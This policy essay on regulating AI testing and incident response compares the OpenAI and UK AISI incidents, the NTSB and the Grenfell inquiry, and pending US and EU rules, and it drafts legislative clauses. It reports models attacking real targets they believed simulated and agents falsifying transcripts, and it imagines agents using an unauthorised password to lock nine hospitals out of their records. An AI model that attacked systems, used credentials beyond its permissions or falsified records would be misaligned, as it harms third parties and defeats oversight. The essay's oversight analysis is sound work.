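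UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and rebuilt the test environment. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests, and that most of them could resume.

On 23 October it published the investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, which examined whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real, a question the first report had left open. The model had often reasoned that the targets were simulated, but its reasons didn't support that conclusion. In simulated replays where its own notes included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that an attack would harm real people.

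Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside the institute's own analysis, counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, which fits the institute's August figures. The institute's basic count had therefore held up for eleven weeks, whereas OpenAI had to widen its account after one week.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
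|---|---|---|
| Time before the tester noticed | About a week, according to Reuters | Three days |
| First public account from the tester | 21 July, after the victim had disclosed a breach | 4 August, a week after discovery |
| What later accounts added | Four other services; earlier warning signs | The model's reasoning; similar behaviour in other models |
| Who investigated | OpenAI; three outsiders for six days | The institute; Anthropic; METR to review |
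| What outsiders could not examine | OpenAI's own investigation and repairs | Not yet known |

The institute handled its incident better, but the incident was also easier to handle. It involved fewer agents and no successful break-in on that scale, and the institute had a week to prepare its statement. The institute also investigated itself. Järviniemi and colleagues worked closely with Anthropic and the two groups discussed their findings, so the agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The institute announced in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and in late October it was still sharing transcripts for that review.

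Voluntary arrangements also vary widely. For four earlier incidents of its own, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR broad access, which was much more generous than OpenAI's six days. A developer with more to hide could offer no access at all. Out-Law reports that some commentators also wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' tools were. Only an investigator independent of the developer can settle that question.

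The institute's pause also raises a problem for any mandate with a deadline. The institute stopped its riskiest tests for about nine weeks, more than twice the 30 days an evaluator might have to test a model. If models are approved automatically when the evaluator misses the deadline, an incident at the evaluator could let several through untested. The mandate should therefore name a reserve evaluator and pause the deadline for the affected tests until the reserve is ready.

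### An investigator separate from the regulator

American aviation has a permanent body that investigates accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress set it up in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, because the board might have to criticise the department's agencies. It writes no safety rules and certifies no aircraft. The president appoints its five members, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to one party.

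After a major accident, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board leave for the site within hours. They can demand records and question witnesses. The board usually publishes a preliminary report of the facts in about a month and aims to determine the probable cause within one or two years. It then makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation doesn't have to accept those addressed to it, but must reply within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses.

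The board doesn't decide who is legally to blame. By law, nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can admit the facts its investigators collected. This restriction makes it easier for engineers and pilots to cooperate. Victims can still sue, and the police and prosecutors can run their own investigation if they suspect a crime.

The board can investigate the regulator because the regulator doesn't control it. In September 2019, for example, the board criticised the assumptions about pilots that the FAA had accepted when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

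The board depends on the companies it investigates. It invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to contribute experts, since few other people understand a particular aircraft, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. Critics have long complained that companies can use this role to steer an investigation. AI investigators would depend on developers even more, because the most important evidence is on the developers' computers.

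According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. An investigator of a failure would also need the evaluators' records and officials' messages, because the evaluators may have made the mistake.

Before a failure, the regulator can reasonably decide what a developer may redact. Afterwards, the regulator is itself under investigation, so that power should also pass to a judge with security clearance.

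A permanent AI board would probably have enough to do even if failures are rare. The two July incidents would have given it plenty of work, and investigating testing incidents and near-misses would keep its staff in practice. The harder problem is finding staff who have not recently worked for a developer or an evaluator. The board could start with a small permanent team and bring in outside experts for each case, after publishing their past employers.

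### Grenfell and the cost of starting from nothing

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a plastic core. The government announced a public inquiry the next day and later appointed a retired judge, Martin Moore-Bick, to lead it. The inquiry's first report, in October 2019, dealt mainly with the night of the fire. The final report appeared on 4 September 2024, more than seven years after the fire.

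The final report looked well beyond the building. It found that the companies that made the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest about their products' safety, and it examined the bodies that should have caught them. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, had tested materials for manufacturers. The inquiry found that its work lacked scientific rigour and that it had left itself open to manipulation by those manufacturers. The British Board of Agrément had issued a misleading certificate for the cladding panels. The inquiry concluded that the Board's need for manufacturers' business conflicted with the independence its work required.

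The government had also missed a warning from a large-scale test in 2001, in which similar panels burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the rules in response.

A failed AI test would need an investigation like the Grenfell Tower inquiry, which examined why the system of testing and certification had let a dangerous product through. But the inquiry took seven years, which would be far too long for AI, because evaluators could pass dozens more frontier models in that time using the same flawed tests. The government banned combustible cladding on new tall residential buildings in 2018, without waiting for the final report. But in the weeks after the fire, it had commissioned fire tests of cladding from the Building Research Establishment, years before the inquiry reported on that body's failings.

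The inquiry was slow partly because it was thorough. It also had to recruit staff, gather documents and agree procedures from scratch, and hearings paused during the pandemic. Like the NTSB, it had no power to rule on legal liability. But many witnesses feared prosecution, and hearings also paused in early 2020 while the attorney general considered their request for protection. Suella Braverman, who became attorney general that February, promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' own oral evidence against them. Police told bereaved families that any decisions on charges could come only after police had considered the final report, so the families had to wait for both.

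An AI board could avoid some of this by publishing in stages. It would first establish what happened, then whether the same flaw affected other models, and later examine the evaluators' contracts and the officials' decisions. Legislators should decide in advance how to protect witnesses. They could bar prosecutors from using a witness's statements to the board against that witness, unless the charge is lying to the board.

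The inquiry recommended that a single new construction regulator should also take over certifying products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but not to let it certify products, arguing that a body that both issued certificates and enforced the rules would have a conflict of interest. The same argument applies to an AI regulator that both approves models and investigates its own approvals.

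### The first day, week, month and year

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides its voluntary guidance for AI training and testing incidents into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of this guidance also applies to a failure, including drills, an agreed severity scale and a way for outsiders to report harm. But reporting, the last stage, should start on the first day after a failure, because people who know they are at risk may be able to protect themselves.

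| By the end of | Limit the harm | Establish the facts | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first day | Apply the published trigger for suspension; warn affected people and organisations | Copy the exact model, its logs and the evaluators' records, and store the copies with the investigator | Name the model, confirm that it had passed, and announce when the next statement is due |
| The first week | Check other models for the same hazard; open interim payments to victims | Hand the investigation to the independent board; begin interviews | Publish the original test report, a provisional count of victims and a list of open questions |
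| The first month | Change the test that missed the hazard; decide whether to extend the suspension | Determine whether the evaluators missed the hazard, never looked for it, or reported it and were overruled | Publish a preliminary report of the facts |
| The first year | Retest models that passed the old test; let the model return only if it passes the new one | Complete the investigation of the developer, the evaluators and the officials | Publish the full report and the replies to its recommendations |

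Staff must copy the evidence early because developers routinely update their models and delete logs. The models may also have altered the record. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. If a model is causing harm, staff should still shut it down at once, preserving what evidence they can as they do.

The first statement should not give a cause or claim that the tests worked properly. Officials will want to defend their evaluators, but a false denial could make an honest mistake look dishonest. Officials can apologise for the harm on the first day, and for particular mistakes once investigators have confirmed them. The people who tested the model should answer the investigators' questions but not help write these statements.

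The evaluator should publish the original test report, even if it is embarrassing, so that reporters can read what the evaluator looked for and found instead of relying on leaks. If the evaluator published the report's hash on release day, anyone can confirm that nobody has edited the text since. The evaluator can withhold any parts that would help someone repeat the attack and say that it has done so.

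By the end of the week, pollsters should also repeat the questions they asked before the failure, and again after the preliminary and final reports. Trust will almost certainly fall in the first week, but that is weak evidence of whether the mandate will survive. The answers after each report will show whether the investigation affected trust, which nobody could measure in 1955.

Testing of other models should continue unless they might share the flaw. Scheele stopped every manufacturer's vaccine for about a week because he didn't know whether the fault was Cutter's alone. An AI regulator with the same doubt could stop issuing new passes that depend on the suspect test, but it should set an end date and publish what it needs to learn by then. If it needs more time, it should have to justify the extension publicly, as it would when delaying a single model.

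If a year isn't long enough to explain why a model behaved as it did, the board should publish what it has established, list the questions it can't answer, and recommend how to test models while they remain open. Salk's vaccine returned to use after inspectors had found practical ways to make it safer, years before scientists settled every argument about how the virus survived.

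## Try a draft mandate on an imagined failure

Legislators can imagine a failure and work out who would have to do what under a bill, so that they find its gaps before a real disaster. They can use the same imagined failure to compare three proposals before the US Congress, a provision that the Massachusetts Senate has passed, and the European Union's AI Act.

### Nine hospitals lose their records

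On 1 March, a frontier model passes 30 days of pre-deployment tests, and its developer releases it the next day. A contractor uses it to build agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer) and sells them to medical laboratories. On 10 May, one laboratory's agents are sending test results to a group of nine hospitals when the hospitals' server starts rejecting the results. The agents find an administrator's password in a shared folder, log in and rewrite the server's access rules. Staff at all nine hospitals lose access to patient records, prescriptions and scans for nine days. The resulting delays in treatment kill two patients and seriously injure 31. The hospitals lose $150 million.

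The evaluator's file contains a related warning from three of 60 conduct tests, in which the model got past a blocked step by using a password nobody had given it. The evaluators graded this as minor because the passwords opened only test machines and the model did no damage with them, though one evaluator objected in writing.

Three in 60 is 5%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%. If customers' agents met 20,000 blocked steps a day, even 1% would mean 200 unauthorised uses of a password every day. The evaluators should have asked how often this would happen in use, but instead they judged how much harm one such act had done in a test.

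This failure falls between a hazard the evaluators missed and one they knowingly allowed. They saw the behaviour and misjudged it in good faith, but newspapers could truthfully report that they knew. How well the mandate survives will depend on whether the public gets the file early and who releases it.

### Where the five texts stand

None of the federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce them again.

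LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the first version of the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote it, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Targeted News Service reports that Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. It is the only bipartisan one of the three proposals, because one of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

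The Massachusetts provision is Section 164 of a larger Senate bill, S.3228, and lapses unless both chambers agree to it by 5 January.

Only the European rules are in force. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

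### Six questions for each text

In the table, "silent" means the legal text has no rule on the point. A dash marks a point to check in the bill's full wording.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | Massachusetts, Section 164 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model, and who paid them? | Independent verification organisations; payer — | Independent verification organisations; payer — | Government evaluators inside the company; payer — | An outside evaluator; payer — | The developer; also outsiders if it signed the code, with exceptions; silent on who pays the outsiders |
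| What did the pass claim? | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The government approved the release | The model met the government's safety standards | No pass: evaluation is not tied to release | No pass: the developer judged the risks acceptable |
| Who can halt the model within three days? | The government can block dangerous models; timing — | The government can block dangerous models; timing — | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Nobody under this provision | The Commission, but no set emergency timetable |
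| What must be published, and when? | — | — | — | — | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, if needed to reduce risk; silent on incident reports |
| Who compensates the patients? | — | — | The developer, for its model's unintended actions against third parties | — | Silent; a separate product liability law applies |
| Who investigates the evaluator? | — | — | — | — | Silent |

All three federal proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ over who does the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, which could be private evaluators that the regulator assigns or ones that the developer chooses and pays. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this choice would affect how evaluators graded the password finding, since an evaluator competing for the developer's next contract has a reason to call it minor.

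Under SAFE, the evaluators would be government staff, so nobody could accuse them of seeking business. But the government would then be responsible for the mistake, because its staff graded the warning and its standards determined what the model had to do to pass.

A pass implies the most under MONITOR, because no advanced model could be sold without approval. After 10 May, the headline would be that the government had approved a model that shut nine hospitals. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so officials could more easily say that they never vouched for the model. That protects the regulator's reputation, but people may ask what the evaluation was for.

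The Massachusetts provision has a different weakness, which is that it would require evaluations at least every 120 days but wouldn't tie them to a model's release. If evaluations were exactly 120 days apart and the release was equally likely to fall on any day in the cycle, there would be a 42% chance (50 days out of 120) that customers used the model for the full ten weeks before the shutdown without a scheduled evaluation. Even if an evaluator had found the problem, the provision would give the state no power to act on it.

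### When two deaths are not a catastrophe

The emergency powers may not cover this failure. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the threshold for a catastrophe was harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

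The hospital shutdown killed or seriously injured 33 people and cost $150 million. Both figures fall well short of the threshold. A second shutdown of the same size would bring the total to 66 victims, so the Secretary could argue that a catastrophe was imminent if other hospitals used the same agents. The developer would reply that the two shutdowns were separate incidents. California's law counts only the harm from a single incident, and if a court read the federal threshold the same way, the model could stay on sale after ten such shutdowns.

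The sponsors of SAFE describe a broader test. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Agents that have just disabled nine hospitals would seem to qualify. Broad wording also gives officials more room for abuse, as critics of the Fable 5 shutdown complained, so courts would need to review emergency orders quickly. The outline includes a promise of due process.

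In the EU, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can skip that step in urgent safety cases. It could therefore act within three days, though nothing obliges it to. National authorities could also order the contractor to withdraw its agents, which might solve the immediate problem without cutting off everyone else who uses the model.

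### Whether the patients are third parties

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The hospital group probably qualifies as a third party because it had not hired the agents. The break-in was also unintended, because nobody told the agents to do it.

Small changes to the story would make the answer less certain. If the hospitals had bought the agents themselves, the developer could argue that they were customers, not third parties. If criminals had told the agents to lock the server, someone would have intended the action, and the victims might have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The patients face another difficulty because the agents acted against a server and the harm reached them through the hospitals. A court could read "against third parties" to include the patients, but Congress could settle the point in one line by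 covering anyone the action injures.

European patients would sue under the new product liability rules, and the evaluator's file would help them. It includes a note that the model had used other people's passwords before release, so the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

### The shutdown under SAFE and under the EU rules

SAFE and the EU rules differ most on who does the testing. SAFE puts government staff inside the company, while the EU rules let the developer evaluate its own model. In this scenario, both are fully in force, and the hospitals are American under SAFE and European under the EU rules. The developer has signed the European code and used an outside evaluator.

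#### Day 3

The hospitals know that somebody used an administrator's password, but on the first day they suspect criminals. On the second day, the contractor works out that its agents were responsible and tells the developer.

Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals. The two days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the report isn't due until day 4. On day 3 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may know only what it has read in the news.

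Under SAFE, the government could learn sooner because its evaluators already work at the company. But their main job is to test models before deployment, so unless the rules also let them see customers' logs, they may know no more than the AI Office. Once the Commerce Secretary knows the cause, an emergency order can stop the model that day. A narrower order that switches off the model's ability to enter passwords in unattended tasks might be enough, and would do less harm to other customers.

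Neither government has any reason yet to look in the evaluator's file, and officials will be tempted to reassure people that the model passed its tests.

#### Week 6

By 21 June the hospitals are working again and reporters want to know whether anyone had seen this coming.

In Europe, the developer should have sent the AI Office a follow-up report, because the code requires one at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation, with outside experts if it wants them. But it has already had the password finding in its own records since March, because a developer that follows the code sends it a report on the model around the time of release, along with any reports from outside evaluators.

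The AI Office's staff may have read the finding and agreed that it was minor, or they may never have read it. The public can't tell, because nobody has to publish the incident reports, and the published summary of the model report can leave out details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken safeguards if published.

In Washington, the government has the file from the start because its own staff wrote it. The SAFE outline would require incident reporting and more transparency from developers, but even if the developer reported everything correctly, the public would still not know what the government's evaluators had written. If the file leaks in week 6, after the Commerce Department has spent a month defending the tests, an honest misjudgement will look like a cover-up.

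#### Month 12

A year later, American patients and hospitals are suing the developer. The government may also seek civil penalties, but it has to name a violation, and the developer will answer that the government's own evaluators called the behaviour minor. The patients could try to sue the government, but a court might treat the evaluators' grading as a discretionary policy decision and dismiss the case.

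The AI Office can fine the European developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. The patients' claims are in national courts and may take several more years. The developer must send the AI Office a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, but no rule requires anyone to examine why the outside evaluator graded the warning as it did.

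By this stage, the natural choice to investigate in both regimes is an agency with a reason to hide its own part in the failure. In America, the Commerce Department employed the evaluators, set the standards and decided whether to halt the model. In Europe, the AI Office received the warning, supervised the developer and decided whether to investigate. America has a partial remedy, because the department's inspector general and the GAO could both investigate without new legislation. The European Ombudsman can look into the AI Office's conduct but can only make recommendations.

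### If the failure comes too early

All this assumes that SAFE has taken full effect. Hashim and colleagues consider its slow start the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, several generations of models later.

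If a hospital shutdown happened in the meantime, officials would have only the least useful part of the mandate, the power to switch off the model. No law would have required a test, and there might be no record of why anyone had thought the model safe. Congress could shorten the gap by requiring developers, from the first day, to preserve test records and accept tests under CAISI's existing agreements. Detailed safety standards could follow.

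The government needs at least part of the 18 months to hire evaluators and write standards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of that bill's July version, warned of "an unprepared, underpowered office". It also pointed out that officials could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. An understaffed office might receive the password finding without anyone reading it, as could have happened at the AI Office in the scenario.

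### What supporters and critics argue

Supporters of SAFE and MONITOR mostly argue that companies should not supervise themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said, citing models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy more gently compared the tests to homework that companies should be able to show before wide release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media and praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

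Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, made a different case for the July FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better, if the verifiers were "accountable for real-world outcomes". His case depends on that condition, and after the hospital shutdown an evaluator would face consequences only if somebody investigated the grading and could take work away from the evaluator.

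Until recently, the fiercest argument was about state law. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Policy Gradients defended this as a limited restriction because states would generally have kept control over how people deploy and use AI. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to both the restriction and the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. In September, Senate negotiators were still combining a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

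None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. In the hospital example, the model could therefore undergo a Massachusetts evaluation after federal testing, and a different evaluator might have graded the password finding differently. Developers would have to pay for both evaluations and could fairly complain if the evaluators repeated the same tests.

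The draft mandate also lacks a route for whistleblowers. The evaluator who objected in writing saw the hazard in time, but if a supervisor had deleted the objection, the evaluator would have had nowhere to take it.

Developers who support regulation do not always support its strongest versions. OpenAI has argued against the Massachusetts evaluations. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but it circulated a draft bill, leaked in October, that Hashim (2026) judged much weaker than FRONTIER. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim also argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

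SAFE would also go beyond testing by letting CAISI require minimum levels of human oversight and limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues regard these powers as SAFE's most important feature, since CAISI could use them to in effect ban fully automated AI research. They would not have helped the hospitals. A legislature that wants both these powers and testing rules could put them in separate bills, so that a fight over the pace of AI development doesn't keep the testing rules from passing.

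### Five clauses for the gaps

CSIS sees an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks, but handling the hospital scenario requires more specific rules. Some American bills may already contain part of what follows, so a drafter should check their wording before adding to them.

The first gap is the warning itself. A single team decided that the password finding was minor, and nobody had to check.

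> Evaluators shall record every test in which a model exceeded its permissions, and estimate how many times a day this would happen in expected use. A second evaluator shall grade each finding before release, without seeing the first evaluator's grade. The record shall include any written dissent.

Even if a second evaluator had agreed with the first, two independent grades and a published objection would have shown that people had considered the hazard seriously. The estimate of 200 incidents a day would also have made a grade of "minor" hard to defend.

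The definition of an emergency needs to cover serious harm that falls short of a catastrophe.

> The Secretary may suspend a model, or one of its features, for up to 14 days if it has contributed to a death or to the loss of an essential service and is likely to do so again. The Secretary shall publish reasons within 48 hours. Only a court may extend the suspension.

"Contributed to" is deliberately broad, and a developer could fairly object that a model might contribute to a death in trivial ways. The time limit, the court and the requirement that the harm be likely to happen again restrict that breadth.

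Publication should not depend on whether officials find it convenient.

> Within seven days of confirming a failure, the regulator must publish the evaluators' original report, including findings graded as minor. It may withhold only details that would help someone repeat the harm, and must state what kind of details it withheld.

Under this rule, the public would have learned of the password finding in May from the regulator, instead of from a leak in June.

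The evaluators, the developer and the regulator should all lose control of the investigation.

> Evaluators, the developer and the regulator shall preserve their records as soon as they suspect a failure and give copies to an independent board within 24 hours. Nobody who tested or approved the model, or decided whether to halt it, may direct the board's investigation. The board shall publish a preliminary report within 30 days.

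In the American case, the board would ask government staff why they graded the finding as they did. In the European case, it would also ask when the AI Office first read the finding. If a legislature can't afford a permanent board at first, it could name an existing accident investigator and lend it AI specialists.

Finally, the patients need money before the lawsuits end.

> Anyone injured in a failure may claim medical costs and lost earnings from the compensation fund without proving fault, and shall receive an interim payment within 60 days. The fund may recover what it pays from whoever is liable. Claimants may still sue for their remaining losses.

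Interim payments of $100,000 to each of the 31 injured patients and each of the two bereaved families would cost the fund $3.3 million. Insurers and the courts would still handle the hospitals' $150 million. A legislature could let hospitals claim from the fund too, but one large hospital group could then use up money meant for injured people, so claims from patients and families should come first.
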